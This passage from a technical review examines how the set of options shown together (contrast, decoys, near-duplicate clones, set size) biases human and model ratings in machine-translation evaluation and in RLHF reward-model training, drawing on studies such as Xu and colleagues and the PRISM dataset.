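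### Up to four translations on a screen

In July 2026, Zouhar and colleagues published a larger test of how the number of translations shown together affects ratings. They used nine machine translations, one human translation and two duplicates to check consistency, although the abstract mentions 12 models. Professional translators judged English-Japanese versions of 97 segments from 38 documents. They saw one, two, three or four versions per screen, marked the errors and scored each version from 0 to 100 in steps of five, with a written description for each band of scores. A translator who saw a document with a given number of versions per screen saw all 12 versions of it that way.

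| Versions per screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two translators' scores | Average gap when one translator scored a duplicate | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Showing three versions per screen cut the time needed by 31%, since translators read the source once for all three. Translators also agreed with each other most at three versions, and Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing that many. But translators were no more consistent with themselves at three versions than at one, and were least consistent at two. They also marked fewer errors whenever they saw several versions, which doesn't fit well with the idea that an error in one translation helps people spot errors in another.

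Agreement can also improve without companion translations. In a smaller experiment with one translation per screen, Zouhar and colleagues compared ordinary ESA with a version that used their clearer guidelines, tutorial and score descriptions. These changes cut the average gap between translators from 15.9 to 13.4 points, nearly as much as two companion translations did in the main experiment.

To look for a set effect, the researchers compared the scores that the same system's output received beside stronger and weaker companions. It scored about half a point lower beside stronger ones, with differences from −0.2 to −1.4 across six versions of the analysis. Similar companions lowered scores by about 0.2 points on average, but the direction was not consistent. The drop beside stronger companions is a contrast effect, but on a 100-point scale it is far smaller than the shifts in Parducci's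 experiments. Written score descriptions, error marking and professional training may all have helped limit the effect, though nobody has tested them separately.

The half-point estimate could be too low. The paper ranks companions by the scores they received. If those scores were given on the same screen as the target's, a translator who scored generously would have raised both, which would hide some of the contrast.

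Showing other translations on the same screen changed scores much more than replacing weak ones with strong ones did. The ten systems averaged 72.9 points when each translation appeared alone, 79.7 with two on a screen, 76.9 with three and 76.8 with four. Laniqo, the lowest-scoring system, scored between 6.5 and 10.7 points higher when shown with others, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 2.1 and 5.0 higher. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 22.4 points to between 16.5 and 18.7. Only six translators answered the exit question about how many versions they could handle. If only about six took part, some of these shifts could come from who judged which document in which condition.

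A developer who pooled ratings from screens showing different numbers of translations could therefore rank the systems in the wrong order. For example, Yolu scored below DeepSeek-V3 in every condition, but its average of 75.0 on two-translation screens was higher than DeepSeek-V3's 72.5 when shown alone. The human translation also rose from fifth place when translations appeared alone to third when three or four appeared together. The higher rank may be more accurate, given the earlier trouble with good human translations, but the experiment had no independent measure of quality to confirm it.

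Ratings of two versions of the same text differed by 22 points on average when each version appeared on its own screen. In the three-version condition, they differed by 18 points if the versions were on separate screens and 13 if they shared one. Zouhar and colleagues interpret the smaller difference as greater consistency. A translator's strictness may drift from screen to screen, and showing the versions together would remove that noise. Assimilation would also produce the same numbers, by making unequal translations look more alike. But the result counts against the most extreme prediction of range-frequency theory, that two items shown together with no others will be rated at opposite ends of the scale.

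WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation as one of the year's largest changes, along with "dynamic sampling" to let people judge every submitted system. A half-point shift would average out if the systems shown together were chosen at random, but it will remain if dynamic sampling shows the strongest systems together more often. Half a point could matter among the top systems, where Gemini and Algharb were only 0.6 points apart on screens showing three versions.

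### Agreement and accuracy

Most of these studies judge an interface by how closely labelers agree. Suppose a translation deserves a 70. Two labelers who see it alone give it 60 and 80, so they disagree by 20 points but average 70. When they see it beside an excellent translation, they give it 62 and 64. Any measure of agreement would favor the side-by-side interface, because they now disagree by only 2 points, but their average is 7 points too low.

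Two labelers may also give a translation similar scores because they both miss most of its errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025) introduced a more demanding protocol, RATE, and compared its error marks with those from WMT's ordinary ESA campaign. The RATE annotators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had found only 21% of the errors that the RATE annotators marked.

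Automatic metrics can agree closely and still be wrong. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used metrics to pick the best of many machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. Three metrics agreed closely across the whole pool, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. Yet 154 of the translations picked by combining two of them appeared to be in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, though a few of these were false alarms. None of the three metrics detected the problem. Choosing the candidate most similar to the other top-ranked ones still left 87 such cases, because several candidates in the same wrong language can raise one another's similarity scores.

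*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) measured labelers' accuracy against professional linguists' error marks on 300 English segments, each with two Russian translations. The labelers had to know both languages but didn't need training in translation. Those who saw the translations side by side found 39% of the experts' errors, against 32% for those who saw them one at a time. The share of labelers' marks that matched the experts' was nearly the same, at about 47% side by side and 46% one at a time. The side-by-side group also picked the experts' preferred translation slightly more often, in 68% of pairs against 65%.

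This is better evidence than agreement among the labelers, but the experts had also rated the translations side by side. If seeing a pair distorts judgment, the side-by-side labelers could match the experts partly because both share the distortion. Planting known errors in otherwise good translations would avoid this problem, since the researchers would already know the right answer. To detect an effect of the set, they would also need to show the same translation alongside different, randomly chosen ones.

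### Language models as evaluators

Popov and colleagues ran the same comparison on language models in October 2026. Each model received either one translation of a source text or both, and wrote a separate error report for each translation. Gemini 3 Flash's overall rankings matched the experts' in 73.3% of pairs when it saw both translations together, compared with 68.0% when it saw them one at a time. GPT-5.4's agreement rose from 67.0% to 68.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 65.7%. When the models ranked translations separately for accuracy and fluency, all three did better with both translations shown together.

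Seeing two translations together did not improve the models' marking of individual errors. They marked fewer false errors but missed more real ones. The share of Gemini's marks that matched the experts' rose from 49% to 54%, but the share of expert-marked errors it found fell from 39% to 33%. The human labelers, by contrast, found more errors when they saw a pair.

A model can get better at ranking translations while finding fewer errors, because ranking depends only on the difference between two translations. If it misses the same mistake in both, its error reports get worse but its ranking doesn't change. Side-by-side evaluation may therefore suit a developer who needs to know which output is better, while single evaluation may suit one who needs a list of faults to fix.

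Reversing the order of the two translations made no significant difference, which is evidence against a strong position bias. But each translation was always paired with the same alternative, so the study measured the effect of showing a model a second translation and did not test whether a better or worse one would have changed the result.

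## How four responses instead of two can reverse a learned reward

The studies of search results and translations tested whether the other items on a screen change a labeler's judgment. A reward model can go wrong even when those items have no effect. Xu and colleagues were the first to state this problem clearly for language models, in a 2023 paper revised in 2024. In their main example, every labeler has fixed tastes and always picks a favorite answer, yet a reward model trained on those choices gives its highest scores to the answers that most labelers like less. This happens because the logit model assumes IIA, which these choices violate for the same reason as the choices among "dog", "cat" and "feline".

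### Two detailed answers and a brief one

Suppose 60% of people prefer detailed answers, 40% prefer brief ones, and nobody cares which of two detailed answers they get. If a screen shows two detailed answers and one brief one, the people who prefer detail split evenly, so each detailed answer gets 30% of the votes and the brief one gets 40%. The brief answer gets the most votes even though most people would rather have a detailed one.

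The logit model therefore gives the brief answer a higher reward than the detailed one, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If the screen had shown one answer of each type, the detailed answer would have had a 60% share and the brief answer 40%, so the detailed answer's reward would have been higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, training on the two-answer screens multiplies the policy's odds of giving a detailed answer rather than a brief one by about 58, while training on the three-answer screens divides them by about 18.

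The reversal happens because the logit model predicts that a type of answer will win more often when more of the answers shown are of that type. If all three answers had equal scores, the model would predict that the two detailed answers together get two thirds of the votes. They get 60%, so training lowers their scores below the third answer's until the model predicts 60%.

The labelers in this example make no mistakes. Their choices even satisfy regularity, since they pick the brief answer 40% of the time whether it appears with one detailed answer or two. The error comes from how the reward model treats labels that correctly record people's tastes, so training labelers better or collecting more labels would not remove it.

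### How lopsided the sets have to be

The mix of answers usually varies from screen to screen. Xu and colleagues therefore assumed that a language model draws each of the K answers on a screen independently, and that each answer has a probability ζ of being detailed. Their Proposition 4 covers sets of three or more. It states that the reward model will favor brief answers, given enough labels, if the share of people who like detailed answers is below

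F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / [1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K].

F is the average share of detailed answers on screens that contain both types, since screens with only one type carry no information about which type is better. As in the three-answer example, the proposition compares this share with the share of votes that detailed answers receive on those screens. If F is larger, detailed answers get a lower score than brief answers.

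The table applies the formula to a language model that gives detailed answers 80% of the time. For the last column, we assume, as before, that 60% of people like detailed answers.

| Answers per screen | F(0.8) | Type with the higher learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Detailed |
| 3 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.66 | Brief |
| 9 | 0.77 | Brief |

With two answers, F is always 0.5, because a mixed pair has one answer of each type. The type that most people like then gets the higher score, however often the language model produces it. As K grows, F approaches ζ, so in very large sets, detailed answers would need the support of more than 80% of people to get the higher score. The learned reward ends up favoring the less popular type because the language model tends to give the popular one.

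Xu and colleagues ran simulations with the same 60% and 80%. When the dataset was large and each set held two answers, the trained policy consistently produced the type that most people liked. When the sets held more than two answers, it consistently produced the other type. They proved the same result for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on the preference data without a separate reward model.

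Such a complete switch depends on the paper's setup, which weakens the penalty for departing from the starting model, relative to the reward, as the dataset grows. A fixed penalty gives a less extreme result. With four answers per screen, the learned reward in this example favors brief answers by about 0.30. If the penalty weight β stays at 0.1, the policy's share of detailed answers falls from 80% to about 17%. Training on pairs would instead raise it above 99%.

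### A test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xu and colleagues also tested the prediction on text from real language models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and sampled 200 responses from each. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short "no", while GPT-4 tended to add who Oppenheimer was. They built two training sets of 800 screens from these responses. Each screen had one response from each model in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second.

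GPT-4 simulated all the annotators. In 30% of cases, it was told to pick the best response for someone who wanted a concise answer, and in the other 70%, for someone who wanted to learn more. It chose a response written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time on both kinds of screen.

The researchers then trained a reward model, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on each set and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's response higher and predicted about 70% of the choices, close to the best possible when annotators' preferences split 70 to 30. The model trained on screens of four tended to score GPT-3.5's response higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing.

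The arithmetic of the earlier example predicts this reversal. When three interchangeable GPT-4 responses share 70% of the choices, each gets about 23%, while the GPT-3.5 response gets 30%. The logit model therefore puts GPT-3.5 ahead by ln(9/7), about 0.25. On the two-response screens, GPT-4 leads by ln(7/3), about 0.85.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary reward-model training produces the predicted error, but much weaker evidence about how often the error occurs with human labelers. The researchers chose how the annotators' tastes were divided, used a three-to-one mix of responses, and reported results for only one question, although they say other questions gave similar results. The simulated annotators also treated GPT-4's responses as nearly interchangeable, and people who saw real differences among those responses would split their votes less evenly.

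Xu and colleagues mention a practical case in which training data comes from choices among more than two responses: tools that suggest several replies to a customer-service agent and learn from the one the agent selects. If most suggestions are versions of the same good reply, agents who prefer it may split their choices among the versions, so that each is chosen less often than an alternative that fewer agents prefer.

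### Why full rankings avoid the reversal

InstructGPT's labelers saw four to nine responses to each prompt, well above the number at which the error can appear. According to the appendix of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they first evaluated each response separately, rating its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then saw all the responses to the prompt on one page and sorted them into ranks. In the published screenshot, the ranks run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). OpenAI encouraged ties when two responses seemed similar in quality.

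Training on every pair in such a ranking avoids the reversal. On the screen with two detailed answers and a brief one, the 60% of people who like detail rank both detailed answers above the brief one, and the other 40% rank both below it. Each detailed answer beats the brief one in 60% of the rankings, and the two detailed answers beat each other equally often. The Bradley-Terry model fits these win rates exactly with a reward gap of ln(3/2) in favor of detail, the same as on two-answer screens. Adding more answers of either type would create more pairs, but each detailed answer would still beat each brief one 60% of the time.

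Xu and colleagues suggested converting choices into pairs as a rough remedy and warned that it might have other flaws, but a simple calculation suggests that it would not remove the reversal if labelers only pick the best answer. Suppose 100 people see this screen, and the developer pairs each winner with both losers. The 60 people who choose a detailed answer each produce one pair in which detail beats brevity. The 40 who choose the brief answer each produce two pairs in which brevity beats detail. The brief answer then has 80 wins to 60 and leads by ln(4/3), as before. Pairing the winner with one randomly chosen loser gives 40 wins to 30, the same ratio.

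A developer who collects full rankings could also train on them with the Plackett-Luce model, but clones then help an answer, whereas they hurt it when labelers pick a single winner. Suppose now that 60% of people like the brief answer, and that it appears with four interchangeable detailed ones. The model treats each ranking as a series of choices. Someone who likes detail picks a detailed answer over the brief one four times, while someone who likes brevity picks the brief answer once, which removes it from the later choices. The 40% who like detail therefore have more influence on the scores, and the detailed answers come out slightly ahead.

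Using pairs does not protect every training method either. Inclusive learning aims for a policy that reflects the variety of people's tastes, and it scores each response by the policy's probability of producing it. Suppose that 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible wordings and 40% prefer an idea that has 100. To match the 60–40 split in each pair, the method makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. The popular idea's total probability is then 15/(15 + 100), or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long responses, because there are many more ways to phrase a long message than a short one.

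InstructGPT's developers converted labelers' rankings into pairs, but the labelers saw all the responses together. If a decoy or a contrast effect changed their judgment, the pairs would reflect that change.

### When pairs depend on the mix

Pairs work perfectly in these examples because there are only two groups of people and two types of answer. With more variety among people and answers, a reward model trained on pairs can also reverse its ranking when someone adds an option.

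*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If red and blue are the only options, blue wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. If green is added and each of the three pairs appears equally often, red beats green every time, but blue beats green only 60% of the time. Red's average win rate is then 70% and blue's is 60%, so red gets the higher reward.

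When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks items by their average win rates, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023. Red therefore gets a reward about 0.31 higher than blue's, although most people still prefer blue. Green resembles a decoy, since everyone ranks it below red while some people rank it above blue, but it hasn't changed anyone's choice between red and blue.

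Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated 2,048 comparisons of this kind and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The policy trained by ordinary RLHF almost never answered "red" when the data included two colors, but did so almost every time when the data included three.

One proposed replacement for reward maximization is a *maximal lottery*, a rule from voting theory. For each pair of options, the rule subtracts the number of people who prefer one from the number who prefer the other. It then assigns the options probabilities that no other assignment would beat on average. An option that wins every head-to-head vote gets all the probability. If the votes form a cycle, with red beating blue, blue beating green and green beating red by equal margins, each color gets a third. A policy trained to approximate this rule chose blue whether or not the data included green,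 and it divided its answers about equally among the colors when preferences formed a cycle. In the cyclic case, the RLHF policy settled on one color, apparently by chance.

The maximal lottery changes how a developer combines labels, so it would not correct labels that the other answers on the screen had already altered. It can also mean that a minority never gets its favorite option. In the color example, the two people who like red best would never get it, because blue wins every vote.

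Near-copies of a response, called clones, can change the result of pairwise training too. Voting theorists use the term *independence of clones* for the requirement that near-copies of an option should not affect the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that this requirement matters more for chatbots than for a group choosing a restaurant, because two chatbot responses may often be very similar, while two restaurants rarely are.

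Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that standard reward-model training on pairs does not meet a version of this requirement. To see why, suppose the dataset in the color example gains near-copies of blue, and every pair still appears equally often. Each blue wins half of its comparisons with the other blues, while red loses 60% of its comparisons with each blue. Red still has the best average when there are two blues, ties with them when there are three, and falls behind when there are four. A developer could therefore change the top answer from red to blue by adding blues to the dataset, with no change in what people want.

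Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the problem with descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three kinds of annotators, who placed different weights on food, art and romance. In the original dataset, descriptions that emphasized romance got the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, the highest average reward went to descriptions that emphasized art.

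Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Near-copies then split the weight that one response would get. With these weights, the average rewards for food, art and romance hardly changed when the clones were added. The method needs a good measure of the distance between responses. The proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in practice a response may appear in only one comparison. They also say that they built the Paris example to show the problem, and that it does not indicate how common clones are in real data.

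How often each pair appears also matters. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Labelers easily notice what makes B better than C, but A's advantages are harder to see. In one version, they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but a reward model trained on equal numbers of each pair ranks B above A.

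The gap is about 0.12. If the developer shows A with B twice as often as the other two pairs, A takes the lead by about 0.09, even though all three win rates stay the same. No set of scores can match all three win rates, so the fitted scores are a compromise that matches the most common pairs best. Pukdee and colleagues derived this weighting for Bradley-Terry training in general.

In Xing's example, uneven attention makes the win rates incompatible with a single set of scores, so the top rank depends on the mix of pairs. Differences in taste can have the same effect, as in the color example. A developer can't tell from the labels alone which explanation is right, because a 60% win rate could reflect a small difference in quality or a large one that many labelers missed.

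### What best-of-three choices can reveal

Larger sets of responses can show *correlated tastes*, which pairs leave out, so Xu and colleagues' results are not enough reason to collect only pairs. Tastes are correlated when a person who likes one response is also likely to like certain others. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies these tastes with a model in which each response's appeal varies from person to person, following a bell curve, and the appeal of similar responses can rise and fall together.

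They proved that pairwise data can never identify these correlations, because with three or more responses, infinitely many patterns of taste produce the same win rates in every pair. In the pet example, the dog and cat lovers' comparisons split evenly between any two of "dog", "cat" and "feline". A population with three separate and equally popular tastes would produce the same even splits.

Asking people to choose among all three words distinguishes the two populations. The dog and cat lovers still choose "dog" half the time, whereas the population with three separate tastes chooses each word a third of the time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the average appeal of every response and all the correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and unit. Their method uses only some of the possible groups of three, and the number it uses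 grows roughly with the square of the number of responses rather than the cube.

A developer who knew the correlations could predict that someone who chose "cat" will also like "feline", and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report better predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets. The votes that cause errors in a logit model are therefore useful in a model that accounts for similar answers.

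Because this model assumes fixed tastes, it can represent two similar answers splitting their votes but not a decoy that raises the share of the answer it resembles. If labelers did respond to decoys, the model would probably attribute some of the change to correlated tastes that the labelers don't have.

### Adding an option to a commercial decision model

The simulated annotators in Xu and colleagues' experiment treated similar responses as substitutes. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, October 2026) reported a weaker form of the same behavior in a much larger test of a different AI system. The test used almost 300,000 queries to Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Rajput and colleagues registered their hypotheses and froze their materials and analysis code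 before taking any measurements.

The task was to choose the correct label for a short text, such as a bank customer's request or a news story. For each text, the researchers first gave Jev only the correct label and the wrong label it was most likely to choose. They then added a third label at the end of the list and measured how the odds between the first two changed. The figures below come from two collections of customer requests and cover only texts for which Jev had given both original labels a probability of at least 5%. They are averages converted from the published shifts in log-odds.

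| Added label | Change in the odds of the correct label against the wrong one |
|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | +5% |
| Random label from the same collection | +3% |
| Similar to the correct label | +1% |
| Similar to the wrong label | +10% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | +43% |

Under IIA, no row would change. When the added label resembled the wrong one, the odds rose, and the confidence interval excluded any fall, so in this test similar labels took probability from each other. An attraction effect would have lowered the odds, because the wrong label would have gained from the comparison. If similar labels take probability from each other, adding a label similar to the correct one should have lowered the odds, but the small change in the table is indistinguishable from zero.

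The paraphrase is the closest match to a cloned answer. It took about a third of the share that it and the original wrong label received together. If Jev had treated the two as fully interchangeable, they would have split that share evenly, and the odds in the table would have doubled. The correct label's probability fell only from 66% to 64%, whereas a logit model would have predicted about 49%. Interpreting Jev's choices with a reward model that assumes IIA would therefore introduce error, though less than it did for the simulated annotators.

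The odds for individual texts changed more than the averages suggest. Even an unrelated topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the odds up or down by 20% to 25%, more than repeating an identical query did. Longer lists had larger effects. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the odds typically changed by a factor of almost three.

Rajput and colleagues removed nearly all of this dependence by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate. They also tested Kev-4B, which scores each option independently, as a reward model does. Its odds barely changed when they added a label, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong label substantially lowered the correct label's probability.

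Eickhoff's search experiment had the opposite result, perhaps because crowd workers took the similarity between two documents as a clue to what the searcher wanted, whereas Jev already had the text it needed to classify. Jev's task also had correct answers, and nobody has run the same test on preferences between chatbot responses. The added labels weren't strictly decoys, because a label that resembles a wrong answer isn't necessarily a worse version of it. Rajput and colleagues left tests of truly dominated options and a direct test of regularity for later work.

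## What has been measured in human labels on chatbot answers

Eickhoff showed people the same search results alongside different sets of other results and compared their labels. No published experiment appears to have done this with chatbot answers. The closest tests used AI systems in place of people. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) changed the third response in a set of three, but its judges were language models. Xu and colleagues argue that human preferences between messages violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but they used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. Rajput and colleagues cite clone and decoy effects in people but tested only AI models.

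Studies of human labelers have varied things other than the set of answers shown, such as the label format, the wording of a question, or whether people read an answer or hear it. They show that labels on chatbot answers change easily. This makes it more plausible that the set also affects labels, but it does not show how much or in which direction.

### Ratings and choices from the same people

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people label responses both alone and in pairs. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference dataset and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. The annotators rated each response by itself from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, saw the two responses together and chose the better one or neither.

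To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev turned the ratings into preferences, counting the higher-rated response as preferred and equal ratings as no preference.

| Labels compared | Same result | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| One person's ratings and choices | 60% | 12% |
| Two people's ratings | 54% | 14% |
| Two people's choices | 59% | 19% |

In the remaining cases, one label favored a response and the other was a tie. People who switched formats therefore agreed with themselves about as often as two people using the same format agreed with each other. Only about a quarter of the response pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other.

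Seeing another answer alongside may have caused some of these changes, but nobody did the same task twice, so ordinary inconsistency could account for many of them. If people who repeated the pairwise task also matched their first answers only 60% of the time, there would be no sign that the set of answers shown had an effect. The rating scale is also coarse, so someone who slightly prefers one of two good responses may give both a 4.

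*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses a better method, random assignment, but on a different task. People learned how a simple environment awarded points, then chose between paths through it. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with versions that encouraged people to compare either the total points along each path or how far each path fell short of the best possible decisions.

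*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites this work as evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift annotators' preferences. Researchers could likewise randomly assign the other answers shown with a given answer.

### Swapped choices that labelers accepted

Wu's March 2026 experiment tested *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for another. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

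Wu had 50 people on the research platform Prolific each compare 20 pairs of AI responses. After 10 of these choices, each person saw a new page with a response presented as the one they had chosen, and had to explain why it was better. On four of those 10 pages, the response was the one they had rejected. The pages did not show the two responses together again or label them A and B.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Thirty-nine people objected to none. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

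The 91% failure rate may overstate how often people missed the swaps. A swap counted as detected only if the written explanation explicitly mentioned it. Some explanations fitted the response the person had actually chosen. In addition, 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps, nine of them only in a questionnaire afterward.

Wu did not vary the other answers shown and made each swap after the participant had chosen, so the result cannot show whether a different accompanying answer would have changed the choice. It does suggest that asking labelers whether the other answers influenced them would be a poor test, because people who accept an answer they did not choose as their own choice are unlikely to notice a slight influence from a third answer.

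Participants' actual choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, so preferences between many of the paired answers were probably weak. The set of answers shown together would bias these labels most, because a small influence can reverse only a weak preference.

Wu also measured how much labeling errors on close calls affect a reward model. Using about 160,000 pairs, Wu reversed 30% of the labels in three ways and trained a small reward model on each version. When the reversed pairs were chosen at random, the model ranked the two responses differently from a model trained on the original labels in 20% of test pairs. This figure was 23% when the reversed pairs were the clearest ones and 40% when they were the closest.

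Wu reversed every label among the closest pairs. Showing another answer alongside those pairs is unlikely to reverse them all, but the comparison still shows that errors on close calls can affect a reward model much more than the overall error rate suggests.

### Four answers on PRISM's opening screen

PRISM, a public dataset, comes closer to the conditions needed to study set effects. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then had 8,011 conversations with language models in late 2023. Each person began a conversation by writing a prompt, which software sent to four models drawn at random from 21. The person then saw up to four answers of around 50 words each.

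Participants scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying the number. The model whose answer scored highest then continued the conversation, giving two alternative answers at each turn.

Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers so that earlier scores would not act as anchors, but people could still compare the answers in front of them. To rank the models, the researchers counted how often each one outscored another on the same screen. This method assumes that the other two answers did not affect the comparison.

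### The same answer scored twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used PRISM to argue that many labels do not record preferences people already had. Some labelers form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and others answer without having one.

The researchers found 136 cases in which the same participant scored responses to nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart. In 70 of them, the prompts matched but the responses differed, so the participant may have had a good reason to score them differently. In 44, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

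Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as having no real preference behind them, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based the classification on the content, the quality of the response, the scores, and their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference.

A set effect is another possible explanation. A plain greeting may look dull next to three lively ones and excellent next to three garbled ones. Range-frequency theory predicts that it would score near the bottom of the scale in the first case and near the top in the second. The classification did not account for the other answers shown, so it cannot rule this out.

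Some cases may have a simpler cause. After the opening turn, both answers on a screen come from the same model and can be identical, and the published filtering steps would not exclude such pairs. A score of 50 can also mean that the participant never moved the slider, and several of the published examples pair a 50 with a score above 90. Because the researchers selected cases with large differences, the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often people repeat their scores.

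The paper's best-known figures come from a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts rather than answers. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. On a 0–100 scale, people with below-average variation by this measure rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than people with above-average variation did.

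The 13 points are the gap between consistent and inconsistent annotators, although the abstract presents them as the effect of filtering out the inconsistent ones. If the two groups are equal in size, that filtering would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The abstract also reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Drawing them only from the more consistent group, instead of from everyone, changed the majority judgment for 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent group changed it for 11. The 18.6% may combine both counts, although only the 17 changes result from removing inconsistent annotators.

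The measure is also debatable, because greater variation within a topic may reflect careful judgment, as when someone rates a mild privacy question low and a serious privacy violation high.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that wording also affects ratings. When PluriHarms participants rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. A follow-up survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, but the difference was significant for only one pair. Two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with an average difference of 17.7 points.

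These results come from changing the answer being rated, not the other answers shown with it. If the set of answers biases every labeler in the same direction, filtering labels for consistency could miss that bias, as could measuring agreement between labelers.

### Reading an answer or hearing it

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had new participants either read 100 pairs of PRISM responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. Each response received about nine ratings in each format. The same response had the higher average rating in both formats for only 53 of the 100 pairs, when chance alone would produce about 50.

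Two groups of nine readers would also disagree on some pairs, even with no change of format. The averages had a reliability of 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, where 1 is perfect. The experiment had no second group of readers, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the change of format. The companion answer stayed the same throughout, so the experiment also cannot show whether the set of answers shown together affects the labels.

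In both formats, participants received the two responses one after the other and rated the later one slightly higher. The study balanced the order, so this was not because the later responses were better. This is a sequence effect, but the researchers did not test whether the quality of the first response affects the rating of the second.

The new readers' ratings also averaged within half a point of PRISM's original scores. This doesn't rule out set effects, even though the new readers saw two responses and PRISM's opening screens showed up to four. Individual scores can move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged, and at least 40 of the pairs seem to come from later turns, where the original participants also saw only two responses.

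### How to test PRISM for set effects

Because software chose the models at random, PRISM's opening screens form a kind of unplanned experiment. An analyst could fit this equation to the scores:

score = average for the target's model + participant's usual generosity + c × average quality of the companions' models + random error.

If companions have no effect on average, c is zero. A negative c means contrast, and a positive c means assimilation.

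The analyst would need to estimate the quality of the companions' models from other participants' screens, because scores from the same screen can rise together, for example after an easy question, and hide contrast. This may have affected Zouhar and colleagues' half-point estimate for translations. The equation also has to include the target's model. A model never appears beside itself, so the best model's companions are slightly weaker on average than the worst model's.

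PRISM has roughly 30,000 scores for opening answers, with a standard deviation of 29.3 across scores in the dataset. If an analyst compared the half shown with stronger answers to the half shown with weaker ones, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.34 points. This estimate ignores correlations between scores from the same person, which could make the standard error larger. The comparison could reliably detect a difference of about one point. It would detect a shift as large as the one Scholer and colleagues measured in relevance labels, a tenth of the scale, but could easily miss a half-point shift like the one in translation.

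Researchers could also use PRISM to test whether the other answers on the screen change which of two models scores higher. If every model had responded, any two would have appeared together on about 229 opening screens, but only about 24 of those would have included a particular third model. They would therefore have to combine many sets of three models. One way would be to use related models, since PRISM includes three sizes of Llama 2 and three versions of Cohere's Command. If participants split their top scores between similar answers, a model should come first less often alongside a related model than alongside an unrelated one of the same quality.

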